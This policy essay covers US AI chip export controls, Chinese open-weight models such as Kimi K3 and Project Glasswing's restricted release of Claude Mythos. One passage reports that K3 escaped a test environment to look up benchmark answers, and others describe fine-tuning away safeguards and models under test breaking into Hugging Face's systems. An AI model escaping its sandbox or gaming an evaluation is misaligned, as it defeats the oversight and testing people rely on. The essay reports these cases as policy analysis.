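The rule would hardly have affected the health ministry. Its records could be summarised with fewer than 53 copies of a large model, and it would run out of money long before it reached the cap on chips. The cap mattered to governments that wanted to train a frontier model and to companies that wanted to rent out computing power on a large scale.

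A government could in theory have trained one model at the threshold by using every chip in the country for two months. This would have been less impressive in 2027 than in 2025 because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The last row also overstates what the rule allowed, since authorised companies had to promise not to train such a model outside the top tier without permission.

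CSIS points out that the national cap would allow only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The number is lower because each new chip is more powerful, so the total computing power permitted stays the same. A capped country would therefore fall behind countries without a cap.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the same cap applied to every middle-tier country "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". The cap did not vary with population, so it came to about 5,500 chips per million people in Switzerland (population 9 million), 900 in Kenya and 34 in India. An equal cap for each country is easy to administer but hard to defend to people in India, whose allowance per person was about one 160th of Switzerland's. The separate allowances for companies would have narrowed the gap only if India had more companies able to qualify.

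### Closed weights and open ones

The rule was also the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (additions and multiplications). CSIS estimates that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were trained with around a tenth of that, so the control was aimed at future models.

Under the rule, an American company could run a controlled model in its own secure data centre in Nairobi, but BIS would normally have refused to let a Kenyan company hold the same weights. Middle-tier countries would therefore have lost the option of having a local company run the best closed models under licence. They would have kept API access, which the rule expressly did not restrict. *Silicon Borders* overstates the rule when it says that models like GPT-4 could not be made available to users in certain countries without authorisation. Data centre companies could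 adapt a controlled model for local use, as long as the adaptation took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training.

BIS exempted open weights. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This is sensible, because withholding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But a Chinese company could therefore loosen the American control by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

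CSIS also noted that a foreign laboratory that trained a controlled model on American chips would need an American licence to pass the weights on, unless it published them. The rule was intended to limit who had powerful models, but this exemption gave some developers a reason to publish theirs. In practice, a company renting out chips might have turned such a laboratory away, since it could not know in advance whether the laboratory would keep its promise to publish.

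### The case for strategic secrecy

Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a broader "strategy of control" behind such rules, which tries to keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies. Its simplest aim is to deny rivals a capability, since a state without enough chips cannot train or run as many strong models, even if its engineers know how. CSIS cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million better ones in the United States.

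The rule also aimed to limit misuse and theft. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which reproduces the rule's preamble, gives the example of a model that helps untrained people make chemical or biological weapons, and also mentions cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Under the rule's security conditions, if a connection was fast enough for someone to copy out a model's weights within six months, the data centre could offer access over that connection only through a narrow API that had been checked for vulnerability to such theft.

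The argument that matters most for AI safety is about lead time. A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend three months testing a new model for dangerous abilities and still be nine months ahead. If it is one month ahead, the same tests put it two months behind, and it will be tempted to skip them. In *Emergency Pod*, an interview with Schneider (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, applies this argument to governments. He says that officials spent a year discussing the diffusion rule alone, and that a country needs a big lead over China to regulate carefully without losing that lead.

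This is a good argument for having a lead, but it works only if someone uses the time for safety. A developer can also use a nine-month lead to win customers or build its next model sooner, and the rule did not require anyone to use it for safety.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, examined how these effects conflict in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people can use what already exists. In the long term, publishing code and research may help followers catch up, until no developer can win the race while using a safety method that takes time or reduces performance. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, and lets outsiders help find faults. It probably also speeds up progress, which is good for people alive today, who may not live to see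 AI that arrives late. For future generations, though, it matters far more that AI arrives safely.

Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness. He thought it plausibly good for both present and future people if developers published their safety techniques and goals. Someone who accepts the argument from lead time can therefore still ask a company to share its safety research with everyone, including rivals, while keeping its weights private.

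Developers now hold stronger models than they release. Some, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are restricted, and the leading companies have others that only their own staff can use. These companies may therefore be further ahead than a comparison of public models suggests, and outsiders cannot tell how they are using their lead. A company might spend months testing an unreleased model, as supporters of the lead-time argument hope, or use it to develop the next one. The diffusion rule would not have opened these internal models to other countries, because a model that stays on computers in the United States is not an export, so France, in the top tier, would have had no better claim to use one than Kenya.

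### Limits on countries that are not rivals

Switzerland, India and Kenya were not about to overtake the United States in AI, so the American government justified limiting their access to chips mainly by the risk of diversion, in which chips reach China through a third country. A smuggler can ship the chips onward, or a Chinese company can rent them where they are. CSIS describes the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every buyer and so tried to reduce the number of spare chips in the world.

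The evidence for this risk varies widely by country. It is strong for Malaysia, where analysts expected data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. CSIS attributes Switzerland's place in the middle tier to its neutrality and India's to its history of nonalignment, but neither is evidence of smuggling. Kenya was in the middle tier only because it was on neither of the other lists.

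The caps look like collective punishment, since a university in Kuala Lumpur could be unable to buy chips because of what a Chinese tenant across town might do. A defender can fairly answer that the caps were a precaution and blamed nobody, just as searching every airport passenger doesn't punish the innocent ones. But a precaution that burdens innocent people must address a serious danger, and it is hard to justify if a milder measure would work about as well.

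The rule itself contained milder measures. Companies seeking their own allowance had to show how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing messages to nearby secure servers. A reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. BIS could also demand audits and withdraw an authorisation. If these checks were enough to trust one company with 320,000 chips, it is hard to see why all other buyers in the country needed a shared limit of 50,000.

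The best argument for a cap over inspections is that inspections take staff, whereas a cap only requires BIS to add up its licences. CNAS (2025) supported the rule's security aims but urged officials to match any revision to what they could enforce. But a shortage of inspectors is a temporary reason for a cap, and a weak one for capping a country that would have welcomed inspections and helped to pay for them. CSIS recommended clear requirements that a middle-tier country could meet to get better treatment. Without them, the Swiss government had no published standard to meet if it wanted to join the top tier.

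The rule was also meant to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, according to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. This aim applies even to a country from which no chips are diverted. McGuire argues that a government can deal with a dangerous model only if the developer is within its jurisdiction and cooperates. If Switzerland had a frontier laboratory, model weights could be stolen from one more place, and there would be another government to persuade in an emergency.

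This is the strongest reason for limiting a friendly country, but it would also be a reason to have fewer developers in the United States, and the rule did nothing to reduce their number. It would also require other countries to rely permanently on American restraint. CSIS says that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is very different from telling it that it was never going to win, in response to the common remark that few middle-tier countries were serious contenders anyway.

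*Silicon Borders* adds an argument from the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade must offer fair gains to all participants. A rule that is fair between rich countries can be unfair to poor ones that start with less. The article also objects to weighing justice against security, since claims of justice may be strict. That seems too strong if it means that no danger could justify a limit, and the article stops short of demanding unrestricted access. It asks powerful states to restrict only truly strategic technologies and to check whether their controls work. The caps would have met the first condition poorly in Switzerland and Kenya, and nobody had a chance to check whether they worked.

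### Objections and repeal

The list split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle. The European Commission objected on the day of publication, saying its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to be particularly bitter, as they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It did not expect the middle tier to side with China, but thought some of these countries might build modest chips and models of their own, much as India built its own supercomputers after the United States restricted sales of Cray machines to it.

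Some middle-tier countries would have gained easier access to advanced chips. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any such chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. It stood to lose sales, as did Oracle, an American cloud company whose planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected on grounds unrelated to company profits, arguing that the government would create an artificial scarcity of chips in about 150 countries and then let a few American companies decide who got them. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned of a two-tiered world order and said the rule might have the opposite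 of its intended effect.

Some American companies opposed the rule, but Anthropic supported it. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic called the rule essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling, and asked the government to strengthen it. Anthropic sells models, not chips, so the rule would have restricted its potential foreign competitors more than its own sales.

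CSIS thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule. But on 13 May 2025, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May. It promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. McGuire said in June 2026 that the administration was still not enforcing the Biden-era control on model weights, although by then it had used its export powers to restrict two particular models.

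### Deals in place of tiers

Without the caps, countries such as Switzerland and Kenya could again buy most chips without a licence. The administration then relaxed the limits on China too, and in January 2026 BIS allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 there, up to half the number sold to American customers. CNAS (2026) estimates that this would permit up to 850,000 chips, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives about 890,000, including a similar chip from AMD. Either number is at least seventeen times the cap that Switzerland would have faced. The two policies came from different administrations and never applied at the same time, and Chinese buyers still need licences. Even so, Washington could hardly go back to rationing friendly countries to keep chips from China while allowing so many sales to China itself.

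In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a narrower rule to stop companies from getting around the controls by using chips remotely in third countries. The rule comes closer to the less restrictive means that critics of the caps had wanted, because it concerns who uses the chips and doesn't limit how many a host country may have. However, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it also requires licences for five more countries, so it is not purely a rule about users.

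For some buyers, access now depends on a deal between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Under the national cap, Qatar could have bought about $1.25 billion worth. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had mentioned leverage in country-to-country deals as one use of chip controls, and a government gets more leverage from negotiating case by case than from publishing a limit. This favors Qatar, which has about 3 million people and large gas revenues, over poor countries, which have less to offer in return.

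The administration also promotes exports directly. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps to sell the packages it selects. The Commerce Department has chosen the first 33 packages, and companies could apply for help with particular sales from 30 November 2026, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) notes that this help is conditional. The department is also setting up a National SI Center as the main gateway for these exports. In August, the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

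A complete package could suit a ministry that has no engineers to assemble one, but it also makes the country dependent on American suppliers for every part, from the chips to the application. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If that happens, most of the help will go to countries that can already pay. The Commerce Department has told companies to base their applications on identified demand in foreign markets, and a health ministry with no budget for AI creates no such demand, however much its clinics would benefit. The programme would be useful to that ministry only if it came with cheap loans or a donor.

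## Chinese open-weight models and what other countries gain from them

American providers do not serve a schoolteacher in Havana, but she can use an open-weight model if she has access to a machine that runs it. Similarly, an American company's list of supported countries does not affect a model that a ministry has already downloaded. Since early 2025, Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models.

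### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released much better closed models within months, and that DeepSeek then updated R1 and nearly caught up again.

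Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, found it the most capable Chinese model of the time, though still behind the leading American ones. The largest Chinese models before July 2026 had 1.6 trillion weights, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot began selling it as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

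Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks such as programming. The weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and that no open-weight model had previously scored so well against closed models.

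The gap has therefore narrowed a good deal since 2024, when the research group Epoch AI estimated it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But a three-point difference on an index is hard to convert into months. Such rankings also go out of date within weeks, because the closed developers keep releasing new models, and they leave out the models those developers keep for internal use.

### What a country receives

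If the health ministry downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, it has a private copy that nobody abroad can switch off, and its staff can keep using the model when the international connection fails.

The ministry can also change the model. Late in 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which adapts Alibaba's open Qwen model to Southeast Asian languages. According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Qwen already supported 119 languages and had been trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. AI Singapore did not have to pay for that training and could spend its money on the region's languages. A university in Malawi could do the same for Chichewa, but someone would first have to collect enough good Chichewa text.

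Open weights can also help with cyber defence. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the American website where most developers publish open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack. A closed model's filters may block the analysis of malicious code because they cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker. A defender with its own copy of an open model can decide what the model may examine.

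Open models may benefit even countries that never download them, because they put downward pressure on prices. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through Moonshot's API, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A ministry negotiating with an American company can cite that price and the option of running the model itself.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

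Whether a country can realistically run the model itself depends on the cost. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, most of the model consists of 896 groups of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

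Moonshot also stores the weights in compressed form, at little more than half a byte each, so the file takes up 1.56 terabytes instead of 2.8. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take about 35 hours.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of free software for running models, says that the easiest set-up is eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, linked closely together, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The smaller number is enough to make the model work, and the larger one is for serving many people at once.

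The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or $2 per chip. The table uses that price for rented chips and Moonshot's API prices for K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3. It assumes 10,000 nurses who each get 20 answers of 500 tokens a day, 250 days a year, and send 1,000 tokens of notes with each question. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the last row assumes that the reasoning is twice as long as the answer and that Moonshot charges for it.

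| Way of using the model | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 32 rented chips, day and night | $560,000 |
| 64 rented chips, day and night | $1,120,000 |
| API for 10,000 nurses, counting answers only | $350,000 |
| API for 10,000 nurses, counting reasoning too | $850,000 |

Running its own copy on 64 chips would cost the ministry between $270,000 and $770,000 a year more than using the API, plus the salaries of the engineers who maintain it. In return, the ministry would have control over the system. Its own copy could become cheaper than the API if the ministry had many more nurses, or lent the machines to schools at night. These figures are only a rough guide, because newer chips cost more per hour but do more work.

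For a large country, $1.12 million is a trivial sum. In 2024 the Indian government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its national AI programme, and $1.12 million is less than half a percent of one year's share. In Malawi, where the average income is about $600 a year, it equals the annual income of about 1,900 people.

If the rented chips are in a foreign data centre, someone abroad can still cut the ministry off. The ministry could move its copy of the model to another cloud, which an API customer can't do, but the clinics would have to wait during the move. To avoid being cut off, the ministry would have to buy the chips. An H200 cost $32,000 in early 2025, so 64 of them would cost about $2 million before servers, electricity and staff.

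### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese state media report very high use. People's Daily cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, which is more than the number of people on Earth, so a large part of it must be repeat downloads, many of them by automated software. Xinhua reports, from Hugging Face's data, that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the site over a year. This is better evidence because it compares models on one site, but it counts huge and tiny models the same. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others.

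OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, counts use instead of downloads. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens there, or about 17 trillion a day, compared with more than 500 trillion a day inside China. People's Daily says they had led the ranking for 29 weeks. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, who pay by the token and can switch models easily, so they are more sensitive to price than most users. They also use a hosted service rather than running their own copies.

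There is less evidence by region. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that DeepSeek was used two to four times as much in Africa as in other regions and had about half of the market in Cuba. Those figures, too, are mainly about a free chatbot that DeepSeek runs on its own computers. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 public generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to a report cited by Özcan and colleagues. GitHub linked the surge indirectly to open AI tools, but it began before R1, so the later Chinese releases cannot have caused it.

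On this evidence, people in poorer countries have so far gained more from cheap or free Chinese services than from having the models' weights. Publishing weights helps keep those services cheap, because a company that does so cannot charge much more than other hosts would. But a Cuban teacher who uses DeepSeek's app could lose access to it, just as she could with an American one.

### What the July 2026 tests found

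Anyone can download the same file as the ministry, including people who want to hack its hospitals. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3's hacking skills through a hosted version just before Moonshot published the weights. The table gives the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, had been the best open-weight model for hacking.

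| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, overall score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws where the attack let the model run any code it liked | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in 10 attempts | | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

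The simulated network had about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. They call the results preliminary, and K3's overall rating comes only from the browser test.

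The testers also switched off safeguards on the closed models to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so a criminal would get less help from the closed models than these scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so K3 might be more useful to a criminal even though it is the weaker model.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, and three months later K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before the open release, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. The removal was responsible, but it reduced the improvement over K3 by less than a sixth. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7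 percent on the same test, so the removal did little to limit what criminals could do with open models.

In July, AISI published an analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its main result was that the gap shrank in 2026 (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

### Safeguards that users can remove

Moonshot cannot recall K3.1 Pro or monitor who uses it. A user can train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests, then share the altered version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems in detail. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate their dangers.

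Tse and colleagues think that misuse of the largest models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. The point about skill is reasonable, but the cost of computing is a much weaker barrier than it looks, and it is a bigger obstacle for poor clinics than for criminals. A ministry has to pay for its chips all year, while an attacker might need them for only one day, and 32 chips cost $1,536 a day at Hyperstack's price.

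Honest users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data made models less safe, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. The Malawian university that teaches a model Chichewa would therefore need to retest its safety in both Chichewa and English. If Moonshot finds a flaw in K3, it can correct its own service the same day, but every ministry with a copy has to learn of the correction and install it.

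The ministry also becomes responsible for keeping the model under control. Constantin recounts that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot itself warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on its user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits. A hospital that lets such a model act on its records needs someone who knows how to set those limits.

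Tse and colleagues recommend that developers act at lower levels of dangerous ability when they plan an open release, because they cannot take the model back afterwards. They do not call for an end to open releases, which they argue have large benefits for research, privacy and neglected languages. Whether a particular release does more good than harm depends heavily on what attackers could already get elsewhere.

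### Political content

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules focus more on matters such as content control than on the dangers of advanced AI. Companies have trained their models accordingly. R1, for example, tended to avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or to give the Chinese government's view.

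This hardly matters for summarising patient records, but it does for a history teacher. Open weights let users change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the result as R1 1776. A criminal would use much the same method to remove a safeguard against hacking, and it is difficult to see how a developer could allow one use and prevent the other.

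A small education ministry would still have trouble finding a model's political slants. Perplexity knew which topics to look for, but nobody can find every slant by reading a model's weights. The ministry would have to ask the model many questions in the local language about regional disputes, and compare the answers with those of models from other countries.

### Why companies give the weights away

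Xinhua describes open weights as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries and contrasts them with the closed approach of Western companies. The Chinese government made similar promises when it proposed a global AI organisation. Publishing models helps poorer countries, but it also helps the companies that publish them.

Moonshot sold K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for about 12. Since few customers can run a model this large, most will buy it from a company that hosts it. K3's licence requires large businesses that sell models as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). The newsletter Interconnected gives the threshold as $20 million of revenue a year and calls it "comically low", because almost every cloud company exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore earn money when other companies host K3, and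 limit how far those companies undercut its price.

The clause could affect a whole country. A ministry may run K3 for its own staff, but a national telephone company would probably need Moonshot's agreement to sell K3 to every clinic and school, the scale at which hosting the model becomes cheapest per user. Moonshot could sue over a breach, but it could not switch the service off. People can also ignore licences. Özcan and colleagues mention claims that the Chinese military used Meta's open models although Meta's licence forbade it.

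The companies' motives matter most for predicting whether they will keep publishing their models. A company that is behind gives up little by publishing, because customers would not pay much for a second-best model, and it gains users, reputation and outside improvements. A company that has almost caught up gives up more, and Moonshot is now close to that position.

The supply of Chinese open-weight models may also depend on American models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and others of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. If Anthropic is right, part of what other countries download for free comes from a closed American model, and better defences against distillation would also slow the development of the open models.

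### Permission from Beijing

In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It said one aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

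The draft treats the ways of sharing a model very differently:

| Way of sharing | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls, even for a model that contains restricted technology |
| Technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source export of restricted technology | Licence needed, by a simplified procedure |
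| Running a model with restricted technology on servers abroad | Covered by the controls |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Export prohibited |

The last row comes from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), which says the same prohibition would cover AI agents that serve national defence and core government work.

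For a country worried about dependence, the draft restricts the wrong kind of access. It requires permission for open weights, which can't be withdrawn once they have been downloaded, but not for API access, which a company or government can cut off. Beijing's reason is understandable, since a government that wants to prevent misuse will worry most about what it cannot take back. The American rule of January 2025 controlled closed weights but exempted open ones, so the Chinese draft is stricter on this point.

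Much depends on how easy the simplified procedure is in practice. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, while the ministry prepares final rules. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks later. The process seems quick so far, with approval possible within six days, but officials could still refuse later releases. If they did, other countries would keep the models they already have, but these would fall further behind each month.

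### The American debate on Chinese models

The research firm Trivium China observed in July that both governments were moving to restrict Chinese open models, with China limiting their spread abroad and the United States limiting their entry. That month the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

Supporters of a restriction can argue that American customers should not reward a company that evades export controls or copies American models, and can point to K3's weak safeguards. But a ban on using the models in the United States would do little about misuse, because the people most likely to attack a hospital would ignore it. Law-abiding companies would lose a cheap product, and defenders would lose the kind of tool that Hugging Face needed in July.

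An American ban could also affect other countries. Hugging Face might have to remove the weights because it is based in New York. They would still be available, if less conveniently, on Chinese alternatives such as AtomGit, which Xinhua says has over 11 million registered users. American cloud companies might refuse to run the models in their data centres abroad, and many ministries have no other data centre to use. The chips that vLLM recommends for K3 are also American. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, as insurance for dependent states, open weights are more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. A ministry that wants this insurance should save its own copies of the weights and the software that runs them before the American or Chinese government changes its rules.

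### Whether open weights give equal access

Open weights come close to giving everyone equal permission to use a model. A hospital in Havana may download the same file as a bank in Paris, and nobody asks where the user was born or who owns the hospital. No API provider in either producer country offers access on such equal terms.

Countries also need the means to run the models they are permitted to use. If every country ran one cluster of 64 chips, the yearly cost would be about five cents per person in Malawi, which has some 21 million people, and less than a tenth of a cent in India. Small countries pay more per person because the model needs the same memory however few people use it. A donor could still cover Malawi's cost. It would be harder to provide engineers, steady electricity and internet connections for the clinics, none of which come with published weights.

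Open weights also do less to equalise countries in competitive uses such as network defence, because companies and governments in the producer states can use unpublished models. They raise the minimum capability available to everyone, but they do not close that gap. They also help attackers, and a country with few security specialists is likely to suffer most from that.

Open weights therefore do more to protect countries from losing access than to reduce inequality. A poor country might sensibly use a cheap API for everyday work and store an open model to run if the service stops. The stored model could be much smaller than K3, since clinics can manage for some months with a less capable model. Neighbouring countries could run a large model by sharing a cluster and its cost, but the others would then depend on the country hosting it.

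## Project Glasswing and the question of whom withholding delays

When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, hospitals and criminals can download them on the same day. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to attack them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but let selected organisations use it to repair software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

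Most of the world's defenders were not selected for access to the model. Withholding it from them makes sense only if doing so holds attackers back enough to make up for the protection these defenders lose.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud division; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay 12.5 times what Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro.

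Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in April, and British banks got access at the end of the month, Computer Weekly reports. Germany's cyber security agency talked to Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access at a meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to a New York Times report relayed in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

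Anthropic could not decide on access alone either. In late April it wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, but the White House objected on grounds of security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint". This matters for fairness because, in a shortage, a new user in Kenya would take chip time from an existing one in Ohio. Without a shortage, only the danger of misuse or theft could justify keeping the Kenyan user out.

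On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they are based in more than 15 countries but does not name them. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a list from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India are high-income countries, and none of the 15 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

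The European Union spent longer asking for access. European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco in late May to request it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to the next version, Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

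Anthropic gave two criteria for the June group. A successful attack on a partner's code had to be potentially catastrophic, which for most partners meant it could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Both criteria are sensible, but they work against small and poor countries. Malawi has some 21 million people, so an attack that shut down every clinic, bank and power station there would affect far fewer than 100 million. And the organisations with the weakest security, which need help most, are the least likely to meet the security requirements.

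### What they repaired

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The table tracks the serious flaws (those rated high or critical) in these projects from discovery to repair.

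| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts checked the flaw | 1,752 |
| The experts found that it was real | 1,587 |
| The experts agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to the project | 530 |
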